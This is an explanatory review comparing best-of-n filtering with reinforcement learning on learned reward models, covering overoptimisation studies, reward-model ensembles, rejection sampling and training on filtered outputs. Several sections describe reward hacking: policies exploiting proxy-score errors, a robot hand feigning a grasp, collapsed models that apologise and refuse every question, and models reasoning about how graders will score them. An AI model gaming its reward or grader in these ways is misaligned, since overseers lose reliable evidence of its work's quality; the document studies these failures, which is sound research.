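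Menick and colleagues also tested a version of GopherCite that could decline to answer. If the chosen answer scored below a fixed threshold, the system replied "I don't know". Declining about 30% of the questions raised the pass rate among those it answered from 80% to over 90% for factual questions, and from 67% to over 80% for explanations. In the simulated shop, a filter that could return nothing kept a correlation that best-of-8 mostly lost. The GopherCite results suggest that real reward models can support such a filter. A fixed threshold requires scores that mean roughly the same thing on different questions. Menick and colleagues may have encouraged this by also training the reward model to predict whether each answer would pass the raters' two tests.

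### A large reward model in place of raters

Human ratings cost too much to measure quality at every stage of a long optimisation run. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, trained on human comparisons. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. The researchers used 90,000 of these pairs to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the gold model's score.

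Under both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the gold score $R$ for each method:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $R$ is zero at the start. The $\beta$ in these formulas is a fitted number, unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. The square root is a natural measure of distance because, if scores follow a bell curve, raising their average by $a$ standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least $a^2/2$ nats. An optimised score should therefore rise roughly in proportion to $d$.

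The expression in brackets is the average gain in gold score per unit of distance. With best-of-n, each further unit of distance lowers it by $\beta_{\text{bon}}$. With RL, it falls by $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ each time the distance grows 2.7-fold, so the decline is more gradual. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives the distance at which the gold score peaks:

$$d_{\text{bon}} = \frac{\alpha_{\text{bon}}}{2\beta_{\text{bon}}}, \qquad d_{\text{RL}} = e^{\alpha_{\text{RL}}/\beta_{\text{RL}} - 1}$$

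For example, if $\alpha_{\text{bon}}$ were 0.6 and $\beta_{\text{bon}}$ were 0.1, the gold score under best-of-n would peak at $d = 3$, which is 9 nats or about 22,000 draws. It would return to its starting level at four times that divergence, which would take more than 10<sup>16</sup> draws. RL can reach divergences that large, and by its formula the gold score returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the divergence of the peak.

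Gao and colleagues chose these formulas by trial and error. They settled on the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 draws, then ran the experiment with 60,000 draws, and the formula predicted the result well. The RL formula can't be right very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite.

Better proxies delayed the fall in gold score. The fitted coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size, and for RL only $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ had to change. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons raised the gold score, but repeating the same ones four times didn't. Optimising a language model with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion brought smaller gains, since the larger model started from a higher score. But its gold score peaked at almost the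 same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same size.

The RL formula also suggests how much fresh ratings might help. Suppose a developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each one. If the fitted numbers stay the same and distances add up, the final gold score is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d + \beta_{\text{RL}} \log k)$$

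Four rounds would then add $1.39\,\beta_{\text{RL}}\,d$ to the score from one round. Gao and colleagues didn't test this, and the formula must fail if the rounds are very short.

### Equal distance or equal score

Which method these results seem to support depends on what is held equal. At equal KL divergence, best-of-n raises the gold score faster than RL but also starts to lower it sooner. This difference arises mostly because RL also makes changes that add KL divergence without affecting the score, so it is weak evidence about which method better preserves quality.

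The two methods look much more alike when compared at the same proxy score. At first, RL needs a higher proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but it later peaks at a higher gold score. On this evidence, filtering is the better choice for a developer who optimises only lightly, while RL might be better for one who can optimise harder and stop near the peak.

The early deficit is what davidad's third premise would predict if training changes an answer's tone before its content. The higher peak is harder to reconcile with that premise. Gao and colleagues don't explain either result, and both come from one family of models with mostly default PPO settings.

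Buck had defended RL by pointing to the KL penalty, but these runs had none, so the similarity between the methods must have some other cause. In separate runs, Gao and colleagues added a penalty. At any given KL divergence, it raised the proxy score but not the gold score, which widened the gap between them. Its effect on the gold score was much like that of stopping training early.

One possible explanation is that the penalty discourages changes that don't raise the proxy score, so more of the model's remaining change goes into raising that score, including where the score is wrong. In theory, an ideally trained model with a KL penalty keeps the base model's average quality at each score, but these runs showed no sign of that benefit. PPO's own limit on each update seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty. Gao and colleagues didn't know why, and they cautioned that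 the result might depend heavily on the training settings.

### What the gold model leaves out

The gold model stands in for raters, so it can't show whether an optimised answer has the quality that raters intended. If raters favour fluent but false answers, a gold model trained on their choices will probably score those answers highly too, and the proxy and gold scores could both rise while accuracy fell. The gap between the two scores measures only how well the smaller proxy model imitates the larger gold model.

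Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They cite a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it was grasping a ball. A perfect model of those raters' judgements would have rewarded the trick. They also note that different reward models may share errors, in which case a gold model would miss some of the damage it is supposed to detect.

In a causal failure, training raises the score without affecting what it stands for. Gao and colleagues expected causal failures to look the same as regressional ones in their curves, so the experiment also can't show how much of RL's loss came from the kind of failure davidad had in mind.

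A gold model may also be less reliable after RL than after filtering. Nakano and colleagues checked their results with a second reward model trained on separate data. They found that it predicted human preferences well, but claimed this only for outputs that hadn't been optimised with RL. If Gao and colleagues' gold model is less reliable on RL-optimised outputs, part of RL's higher peak could be measurement error.

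### Several reward models instead of one

Coste and colleagues repeated the experiment with public models and reproduced its main pattern. Their language model had 1.4 billion parameters, their proxy reward models had 7 million to 1.3 billion, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences was the gold standard. They also ran versions with a random 25% of the labels wrong, to imitate disagreement between raters.

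They wanted to know whether five reward models would resist overoptimisation better than one. The five learned from the same data but started from different random settings and saw the examples in a different order. Coste and colleagues combined their scores in three ways:

- **Mean**: the average of the five scores.
- **Worst case**: the lowest of the five.
- **Uncertainty-weighted**: the average minus a multiple of the variance between the five.

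Suppose four reward models give an answer 1 point and the fifth gives it 9, while all five give another answer 2 points. The first answer has the higher mean, 2.6 to 2, but the second scores higher in the worst case, 2 to 1. Uncertainty weighting, which here subtracts half the variance from the mean, also favours the second answer, because it lowers the first answer's score to about −2.5 and leaves the second's at 2.

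For best-of-n, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scores prevented any visible overoptimisation, even with 12,500 draws. The plain mean of the reward models' scores still led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy. Compared with the average result from a single reward model, using several raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

With PPO, the two cautious scores reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without a noticeable loss of performance. With a single reward model, eliminating it took a penalty of 0.2, which lowered the gold score. So a KL penalty can be useful alongside a more cautious score, even if it does little for a single reward model.

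This doesn't prove that RL exploits errors more than filtering does, because PPO moved the outputs much further from the original model. Some runs exceeded a KL divergence of 150 nats, while best-of-12,500 reaches only 8.4. But when PPO optimised the mean score of the five reward models, it did exploit their errors by moving towards answers on which they disagreed. With noisy labels, the variance between their scores grew about 2.5-fold, compared with only about 20% when PPO optimised the uncertainty-weighted score.

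Five reward models trained on the same ratings can't correct a mistake that most raters make. If raters systematically reward confident falsehoods, all five models will probably learn to reward them too, and their scores will agree. This experiment used random label errors, so it doesn't test that case. Adding reward models addresses the small model's errors in imitating raters, which is a different problem from the one in davidad's first premise.

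### Which scoring errors mislead training

A scoring error can affect the two methods differently. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, worked out how errors affect policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO and GRPO. In the simplest case they analyse, the model has a separate logit for each answer to a single prompt, and each logit changes at the rate

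$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's current probability, $r(y)$ is its proxy score and $\bar r$ is the model's current average score. Answers that score below average lose ground, so it usually makes little difference exactly how low their scores are. Very improbable answers also have little effect, at least over a limited period of training.

Shang and colleagues proved that wrongly scoring mediocre answers as poor can save an arbitrarily large amount of training time. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are excellent, 30% are mediocre and 69% are poor, with correct scores of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average score is −0.44, so mediocre answers score 1.24 above it. If we treat each group as a single answer, the mediocre answer's logit rises at a rate of $0.30 \times 1.24$, about 26 times as fast as the excellent one's. Training therefore concentrates on the mediocre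 answer and may stay there for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 as well, only the excellent answer scores above average, and training moves towards it directly.

The same error, scoring mediocre answers as low as poor ones, would hurt an ordinary filter. With correct scores, best-of-16 returns an excellent answer 15% of the time and a mediocre one 85% of the time. With the error, it still returns an excellent answer 15% of the time, but it returns a mediocre one only 26% of the time and a poor one 59% of the time.

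Rare errors can have the opposite effect. If one draft in 10,000 is worthless but gets the top score, best-of-60,000 sampling almost always returns it. Policy-gradient training may barely raise the draft's probability for a long time, because the logit of such an unlikely draft rises slowly. This protection is limited in a real network, where reinforcing similar answers could also make the worthless one more common. The analysis also assumes exact gradients and a single prompt.

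Shang and colleagues then tested whether their categories help developers choose a reward model. They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models and measured the improvement with another reward model. The usual measure, how often a reward model ranks pairs of answers correctly, was a poor guide to which one trained the best language model. A version that excluded errors unlikely to affect training was usually a better guide, but its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

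They also found that partial credit can slow training. When a small Qwen model had to satisfy two instructions and one was much easier, giving half a point for each could lead it to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only full success could teach it both. This seems to conflict with Clay and colleagues' experiments, in which partial credit made rare solutions common. The explanation may be that partial credit helps when full successes are too rare for training to find without it, but can hinder learning when the model already produces some.

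### Accurate judges can be poor trainers

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports a similar gap between accuracy and usefulness in creative writing. A generative reward model, or judge, is a language model that reads two outputs and writes a verdict on which is better. Some of the judges in the study reasoned before giving a verdict, and others answered immediately. All of them learned from the verdicts of a 32-billion-parameter gold judge, which had learned from votes on stories posted to Reddit.

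The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge on a fixed set of human-written stories more often than the judges that answered immediately did. Raychev and colleagues then used both kinds of judge to train language models with online DPO, which repeatedly draws new pairs of outputs from the current model and learns from the judge's choices. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the model trained with the judge that answered immediately reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge. More training could also make a judge worse for this purpose. One judge trained a better writer when it was 79.2% accurate on the fixed test than after further training had raised its accuracy to 82.3%.

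The problem is probably that a fixed test can't cover the new kinds of text a model produces as it learns, although Raychev and colleagues didn't establish the cause. If so, fixed tests should be a better guide for filtering than for reinforcement learning, provided they use drafts from the model that the developer will filter. The study didn't include best-of-n, so it can't confirm this.

Making the judge larger generally helped, even when it was already larger than the model being trained, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding on larger proxies. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, a 4-billion-parameter language model peaked after about 320 steps and an 8-billion-parameter one after about 130. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, a larger model peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller one. The two studies used different training methods and measures of progress, but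 the newer result gives some reason to expect stronger models to exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner.

The gold judge's ratings may have favoured writers trained by similar judges, because it was also a model that answered without reasoning. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the writers trained by such judges only 42 times. Repetitive writers could also be rated highly. In one case, 94% of the outputs from a writer's best-rated version began with the same line.

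### Filtering a model after RL

Filtering an RL model's outputs works better when they vary, but the model must also be able to produce a good answer to an unfamiliar question. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) summarises a study by Kirk and colleagues (2023) that compared PPO-based RLHF with fine-tuning on demonstrations. The RLHF models coped better with inputs unlike their training data, while the fine-tuned models produced more varied outputs, which suggests that each kind of model has an advantage as a source of drafts. According to *The Best of N Worlds* (2025), later research on reasoning models found a similar trade-off, in which a better first answer usually came with less diversity. This helps explain why base models can catch up with reasoning models over many attempts.

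In an extreme example from *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters using RLOO, a policy-gradient method similar to GRPO. The reward combined five separately learned scores for coherence, complexity, correctness, helpfulness and verbosity. Simpler answers scored higher on complexity, and shorter answers scored higher on verbosity. The researchers then drew the same number of answers from the trained and untrained models, took each model's best score on one of the five measures, and recorded how often the trained model matched or beat the untrained one.

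| Answers drawn from each model | Average of the five | Correctness | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.4% | 38.8% | 84.6% |
| 2 | 46.4% | 21.2% | 77.7% |
| 3 | 40.3% | 13.9% | 72.8% |
| 5 | 33.8% | 7.0% | 66.9% |

The trained model did better when each model gave one answer, but clearly worse when each gave five. It had collapsed into giving the same reply, an apology for being unable to discuss politics. That reply was short and simple, so it scored well on two of the five measures whatever the question. Sampling it five times gained nothing, while the untrained model produced five different answers that might beat it.

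This collapse shows how choosing a model by its proxy score can go wrong. Pásztor and colleagues tried several learning rates and KL penalties, and kept the settings whose model most often beat the untrained one on the combined score. This selected the weakest penalty and a model that didn't answer the question. Even when each model gave only one answer, the trained model did worse on correctness and helpfulness.

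But RL doesn't always cause such a collapse. Another method uses pairwise preferences and compares the model's outputs with those of a mixture of its current and original versions. A model trained this way won 72.6% of comparisons with one answer and 71.8% with five. All these figures come from learned scorers that were unreliable. The one for correctness agreed with human annotators on only 61% of test pairs.

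### Checking the answers themselves

None of these comparisons between RL and filtering matched the proxy scores and then checked the answers against known facts. Nakano, Menick and their colleagues relied on raters, while Gao, Coste, Pásztor and their colleagues relied on learned models. Davidad's argument is about what raters miss, so testing it requires a final measure that doesn't depend on their approval.

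Researchers have run parts of that test separately. Wen and colleagues measured correctness before and after RL on human approval, but didn't test filtering. Huang and colleagues measured the accuracy of filtered answers to mathematics and chemistry questions, but didn't train a model against the same scores. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) also tested best-of-n on mathematics, science and programming questions with checkable answers. In mathematics, reward models that scored each step of a solution consistently chose better answers than reward models that scored only the whole solution.

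A direct test could use questions like these but train the reward model on the judgements of people who lack the time or knowledge to check the answers. Researchers would then compare the accuracy of filtering and training at equal average proxy scores. They would need to repeat this at several scores, because Gao and colleagues found that the better method can change as optimisation gets stronger. They should also include runs with and without a KL penalty, and record whether right answers remain more common among high-scoring outputs.

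## What filtering costs, and training on filtered outputs

Comparing the two methods at equal proxy scores assumes that filtering can reach those scores. Erik Jenner objected that people almost never filter hard enough to reach them. The number of outputs they would have to generate largely determines whether they could.

### How many draws a higher score takes

Suppose a base model's scores for a prompt follow a bell curve. About 2.3% of its outputs score at least two standard deviations above the mean, so finding one takes 44 draws on average. Best-of-n needs fewer draws for its selected outputs to average two standard deviations above the mean, because those that score higher offset those that fall short.

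| Target (standard deviations above average) | Average draws to find one such output | n for which best-of-n averages the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 44 | 27 |
| 3 | 740 | 440 |
| 4 | 32,000 | 18,500 |
| 5 | 3.5 million | 2 million |

The number of draws needed grows faster with each further standard deviation. Going from two to three multiplies it by about 17, and going from four to five multiplies it by about 110. The ten trillion draws that LawrenceC mentioned in the thread would reach more than seven standard deviations. The WebGPT and GopherCite researchers used best-of-64, which averages about 2.35 standard deviations.

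So Jenner is right about training runs that optimise hard, which can reach scores no practical filter will match. But filtering doesn't always optimise less than training. In WebGPT, best-of-64 did better than RL, perhaps because it had optimised harder.

The compute that filtering requires also discourages developers from taking it too far. Filtering much harder takes more compute on every query, whereas another thousand training steps take the same amount whether quality is rising or falling. This is a real practical advantage for filtering, but it comes from stopping early, which a developer can also do when training a model.

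### Long answers and long tasks

Filtering takes more samples when answers are longer. Suppose an answer's score is the sum of independent scores for its paragraphs, and a developer wants to raise the average paragraph score by half a standard deviation. For an answer with $m$ paragraphs, the total must rise by $0.5m$ times the standard deviation of one paragraph's score. But the total's standard deviation is only $\sqrt m$ times that of one paragraph, because good and bad paragraphs partly cancel, so the target is $0.5\sqrt m$ standard deviations above the average total. To reach it, the developer has to sample about 6 answers if they have 4 paragraphs, 44 for 16 paragraphs, 740 for 36 and 32,000 for 64.

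Filtering each paragraph as the model writes it would take far less compute. Best-of-2 raises a paragraph's average score by 0.56 standard deviations and only doubles the compute, however long the answer. But it needs a reward model that can score unfinished text, and the limits on rare harms for each paragraph multiply together, as they do when a filter chooses each of an agent's steps.

Tasks with many steps have a similar problem. If an AI agent gets each step right 90% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes 20 steps in about one attempt in 8 and 50 steps in about one in 190. At 80% per step, it completes 50 steps in about one attempt in 70,000. Training that raised the reliability of each step from 90% to 99% would raise the success rate on the 50-step task to 61%. Real agents correct some of their mistakes, so these figures overstate the difficulty, but a small improvement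 in the model can still be worth more than thousands of extra draws.

### Training on the winners

Developers can avoid drawing n outputs for every query by filtering once beforehand and fine-tuning the model on the outputs the filter selects. Lambert calls this rejection sampling. He describes it as very widely used but poorly documented, and says developers apply it after instruction tuning, after RL on human preferences, or after RL on checkable answers. Successful versions have drawn 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt. Rejection sampling is hard to classify as either filtering or RL, because it selects outputs as a filter does but also changes the model's weights.

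With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the training loss is lowest when the model matches the filtered distribution exactly. One ideal round of training therefore preserves everything filtering would, including the n-fold limit on how much more likely rare harms can become. The developer then needs to generate only one output per query.

A real model also has to answer prompts outside its training set, where it may not copy the filtered distribution. In the earlier example of polished and rough answers, filtering for polish produces a training set in which 80% of the answers are right, but a model that learns from it only to polish its answers will still be right just 60% of the time. The training procedure doesn't check for this, so even a single round exposes the developer to the problem in davidad's third premise.

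The training set also depends on how the developer picks the winners. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four answers to each. Taking the best answer to each prompt covers all five prompts, but taking the five highest scores overall gives two answers to one prompt and none to another. The second rule can leave out prompts that the model answers badly, but it works only if scores are comparable between prompts.

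Meta used only rejection sampling for the chat versions of Llama 2, its 2023 open-weight model, up to the fourth version, and after that it ran PPO on top. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated several answers to each prompt, and Meta fine-tuned it on the answer that a reward model scored highest. Meta kept collecting human comparisons of the latest model's answers, because a reward model becomes less accurate as the outputs it scores change. Meta fine-tuned the smaller Llama 2 models on the largest model's selected answers rather than on filtered outputs of their own.

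For the first three versions, Meta trained only on the best answers from the previous version. The third version was worse than earlier ones at some things, such as writing poems that rhyme. Presumably, the reward models had not penalised the loss of rhyme enough to prevent it. Meta then added the best answers from all the earlier versions to the training data and reported a considerable improvement, but gave no figures.

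### What repeated rounds do

Suppose a developer repeatedly trains a model to copy its own best-of-$n$ outputs, and each round of training copies them exactly. The chance that an output ranks below quantile $u$ of the base model's outputs is $u$ at the start, $u^n$ after one round and $(u^n)^n = u^{n^2}$ after two. After $k$ rounds, a single draw from the model has the same distribution as best-of-$n^k$ from the base model.

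This changes the tradeoff. In the earlier case, one draft in 10,000 is worthless but gets the top score, and one in 100 is excellent and scores just below it.

| Rounds of best-of-16 | Equivalent single filter | Draws per training prompt | Worthless drafts | Excellent drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | best-of-16 | 16 | 0.16% | 15% |
| 2 | best-of-256 | 32 | 2.5% | 90% |
| 3 | best-of-4,096 | 48 | 34% | 66% |
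| 4 | best-of-65,536 | 64 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Four rounds of filtering and training, each using little compute, do as much damage as a single filter that would take too much compute for almost anyone to run. In practice, each round copies the filter imperfectly, and fresh ratings like Meta's could catch the worthless drafts once they became common, provided that raters can recognise them. Without fresh ratings, the compute needed for heavy filtering no longer limits the damage, and that limit was what made filtering look safe.

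Once every output passes a fixed threshold, further ideal rounds of filtering at that threshold leave the distribution unchanged. Best-of-n, by contrast, still selects some outputs over others, however good they all are.

The size of each round decides how close the method comes to RL. If the developer takes only one small training step before drawing new outputs, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\,n\,F(r(y))^{\,n-1}\;\nabla\log\pi(y)\Big]$$

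where $\nabla\log\pi(y)$ is the change in the weights that makes output $y$ more probable, and $F$ is now the output's rank among the *current* model's outputs. This is exactly the policy-gradient update for a reward of $nF^{n-1}$. It is RL in all but name. The reward depends on rank and can't exceed n, so one enormous score can't dominate an update, but nothing holds the model near its starting point. Meta itself classed rejection sampling as an RL algorithm, and observed that repeating it made it less different from PPO.

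### One step at a time: SuperHF

Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, tested this borderline version. Their software draws a batch of outputs, for example 16, keeps the one with the highest score, takes one training step on it, and draws again from the updated model. They added a KL penalty, but with the two distributions in the opposite order from the usual RLHF penalty:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{filtered}}\,\|\,\pi) + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{base}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

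A model that fully minimised this objective for a fixed filtered distribution would become a mixture of that distribution and the base model, with the base model's share equal to $\beta/(1+\beta)$. At the penalty of $\beta = 0.35$ used in one comparison, that share is about 26%. If every round reached this minimum, the base model would keep its share however many rounds followed, though the other 74% could still collapse.

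The penalty lowered scores slightly but kept the model's replies almost as varied as the original model's. Without it, the model got the highest scores but gave nearly the same reply to different prompts. Models that collapsed this way in these experiments tended to apologise and refuse, claim to work in technical support, or add platitudes to every answer.

Mukobi and colleagues compared SuperHF with PPO and best-of-16, using language models with about 7 billion parameters. When training started from an instruction-tuned model, both PPO and SuperHF reached higher average proxy scores than best-of-16, as Jenner's objection would predict, and SuperHF scored highest. GPT-4, whose ratings neither method had optimised for, compared answers from eight models. It also rated this SuperHF model best, and it rated the PPO models well below the model they had started from.

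SuperHF also improved the instruction-tuned model's calibration, while PPO worsened it. The squared gap between the model's confidence in its multiple-choice answers and how often they were right was 0.0081 before either method, 0.0102 after PPO and 0.0050 after SuperHF. This is encouraging for davidad's argument, since confidence is one of the signals that training on ratings can make unreliable. But when training started from the raw pretrained model, PPO and SuperHF improved calibration by about the same amount. SuperHF also did badly with GPT-4 from that starting point, so training on filtered outputs doesn't reliably prevent overoptimisation.

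I'd expect part of SuperHF's lead to come from how hard PPO was to tune.

The researchers spent months and hundreds of runs getting PPO to work acceptably. In their sweeps over training settings, the average score rose in only 15% of PPO runs, compared with 85% of SuperHF runs. SuperHF took about six times as long to train but needed much less tuning.

### Copying best-of-n in one round: BoNBoN

Gui and colleagues wanted to keep the filtered distribution, which they had proved nearly optimal for win rate at a given KL divergence. They drew eight answers per prompt from a 2.8-billion-parameter model and trained on them once, without resampling.

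Fine-tuning on the winners alone barely improved the model. In theory this should reproduce best-of-8, but it learns slowly because it throws away seven answers out of eight. Gui and colleagues therefore used the worst answer too. By the rank formula for best-of-n, the log-ratio between the best and worst of n draws should grow, on average, by

$$(n-1)\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n-1}\right)$$

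For n = 8, this gap is about 18 nats. Training towards it was much more efficient, but a model can widen the gap by making both answers less likely, as long as the worst answer's probability falls further. In practice, the lost probability went to very long answers. BoNBoN prevents this by combining the two objectives, so that the best answer has to stay likely.

On a dialogue task, the combined method, BoNBoN, reached a win rate of around 85% with little change in answer length. This is close to the 89% that best-of-8 achieves in theory. DPO and a similar method nearly doubled the average length at BoNBoN's win rate. Estimated KL divergence often did not reflect these changes in length, which is a reason not to use it as the only measure of side effects.

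This is the best evidence that one round of training can keep most of a filter's behaviour. It doesn't show whether the filter selected for the right qualities, because the same reward model was used to select the training answers and score the results.

### Learning to recognise or learning to produce

A developer with a fixed budget for data could spend it on demonstrations, which teach a model to produce good answers, or on scored answers, which teach a reward model to recognise them. In *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn* (AISTATS 2026), Somerstep, Raman and colleagues (2025) worked out which does better in a simplified setting where an answer is a string of $T$ bits and each bit is either right or wrong. One learner imitates ideal demonstrations, while the other trains a reward model on correctly labelled outputs from the base model and uses it for best-of-n.

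If the learner can represent the target exactly, imitation usually does better than best-of-n. The number of demonstrations it needs grows only with $\log T$. When only the last bit of an answer counts, the number of examples best-of-n needs can grow in proportion to $T$, because the reward model has to learn how the whole string determines that bit. Best-of-n also needs coverage, meaning that the base model must be right often enough on every prompt. With 1,000 training examples, the formula gives about 66 draws if the base model is right at least 10% of the time on every prompt, and about 10 draws if it is right half the time.

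If the learner can't represent the target, imitation can fail completely. Suppose one available model predicts nine of every ten bits correctly when it sees the correct earlier bits, but its one mistake comes early and makes everything after it wrong. Another gets many intermediate bits wrong but always ends on the right answer. Imitation selects the model with the most matching bits, which is the first one, and its final answer is always wrong. Somerstep and colleagues proved that this can happen even with unlimited perfect demonstrations. Best-of-n still gets a useful share of answers right if some available reward model is fairly accurate.

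A different problem occurs when the learner could represent the target but the demonstrations vary, for example because they reach the right answer in different ways. Imitation and best-of-n then both eventually succeed, but only imitation can need more data as answers get longer.

Somerstep and colleagues conclude that developers should favour fine-tuning when the model can represent the target, and expect more models to meet this condition as they become more capable. Their result applies only loosely to rejection sampling, where the demonstrations are the model's own selected outputs. Because these outputs vary and some are wrong, the closest match in their analysis is probably the case with varied demonstrations. The labels in their analysis are also correct, whereas a reward model trained on human approval would learn the raters' mistakes.

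### Training a model that someone will filter

RL can also make it less likely that a later filter will have a correct answer to choose. *The Best of N Worlds* measured this on programming problems with a Qwen coding model. Ordinary GRPO training raised the share of contest problems the model solved on its first attempt from 21.1% to 25.7%, but lowered the share it solved within 128 attempts from 54.1% to 51.6%. Training had made the model's usual solutions more reliable, but the model now almost never produced some of its rarer correct ones.

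The paper's remedy is to train for max@k, the expected best score among k outputs. The software draws a group of outputs and considers every subset of size k. Each output's new reward is proportional to the sum of the best scores in the subsets that contain it. Suppose four programs pass 0%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the tests, and k is 2. Their new rewards are 0.28, 0.28, 0.33 and 0.50, with an average of 0.35. Ordinary training would reinforce the program that scored 50%, because it beat the average score of 42.5%. Under the new rewards it falls slightly below average, because only the best score in each subset counts. The paper also derives a version that can reuse slightly outdated samples, as most efficient RL software does.

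The table gives the average percentage of tests passed on two sets of problems, for one draw and for the best of 128.

| Training | CodeContests, 1 draw | CodeContests, best of 128 | LiveCodeBench, 1 draw | LiveCodeBench, best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 71.0 | 26.6 | 59.8 |
| Ordinary RL, one pass | 39.7 | 68.8 | 33.9 | 58.6 |
| Ordinary RL, four passes with reused samples | 40.4 | 70.3 | 34.7 | 62.7 |
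| max@k training, one pass | 37.0 | 71.8 | 33.8 | 61.6 |

Training for max@k improved both columns on both sets, although it gave up some first-attempt accuracy on CodeContests. Ordinary RL doesn't always cause a loss, since the longer run did best on LiveCodeBench.

These results come from choosing the best program with real tests. If a learned score replaced the tests, max@k training could make things worse, because it rewards a model for occasionally producing an output with an extreme score, and extreme scores are the most likely to be wrong.

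### Filtering on top of RL

Developers often use both methods. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported that the model fixed 77.2% of the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems, without parallel sampling. It also published "high compute" results, in which the figure rose to 82%. For these, according to R&D World, Anthropic ran several attempts in parallel, discarded any that broke the visible tests, and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest.

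*SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* describes a similar scorer for the coding agent OpenHands. The agent's developers trained a critic on records of earlier attempts, using the final test results to estimate how promising each step had been. Choosing among five attempts with the critic raised the success rate from 60.6% to 66.4%, and they found this worked better than prompting an existing model to choose.

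Other systems use the same model to write and judge answers. *$V_1$* (2026) trains one model to write solutions and to compare pairs of them, and reports that this improves the results of parallel sampling. This keeps the judge trained on the kind of drafts it will see. But a judge may miss errors that come from misconceptions it shares with the model that wrote the answer, and tuned models tend to be overconfident in answers presented as their own.

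OpenAI described the Pro version of GPT-5 as its GPT-5 Thinking model with parallel computation added. It did not repeat its safety evaluations on the Pro version because it considered the ordinary model's results strong proxies. The n-fold limit on rare harms partly supports this if the system returns one of its drafts unchanged. The limit is less reassuring for common faults, or if the system combines several drafts into a new answer.

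### What is left for the filter to preserve

Davidad's second premise was about text prediction, but a filter on an RL-trained model selects from outputs that training has already optimised for a score.

In the simulated shop, for example, if a filter passed only claims that a product had the wanted feature, 73% of those claims would be true before RLHF but 39% afterwards. Best-of-8 on the trained model would claim the feature for almost every product and be right 33% of the time, no more often than if it ignored the product information.

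Filtering a trained model's outputs also weakens the limit on rare harms, because the limit now applies relative to the trained model instead of the base model. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and ideal training with a KL penalty has raised the average by two standard deviations. Training alone has then made an output four standard deviations above the original average about 400 times as likely. Best-of-16 could multiply that by up to 16, making the output up to about 6,500 times as likely as under the base model. With 16 draws per query, the combination raises the average score to 3.77 standard deviations above the original. Filtering the base model alone would take about 7,000 draws per query to match that. Filtering a trained model therefore optimises very hard with few draws, which is risky if the score is wrong about the highest-scoring outputs.

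A trained model might write with its grader in mind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. If a model chooses visible features because it expects a grader to like them, those features are weaker evidence of the quality of its work, and a filter that selects for them is less able to pick out good work.

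The effect depends on what the earlier training rewarded. RL against software tests can improve a model's drafts in ways that a filter can use, and Anthropic's first selection step discards failures using tests rather than anyone's impression of the code. Training and filtering with the same model of human approval is the least promising combination, because the filter then selects for the features that training has already inflated. A scorer with information that the training reward lacked, such as a test result or a source checked against the claim, can still separate good drafts from merely convincing ones.
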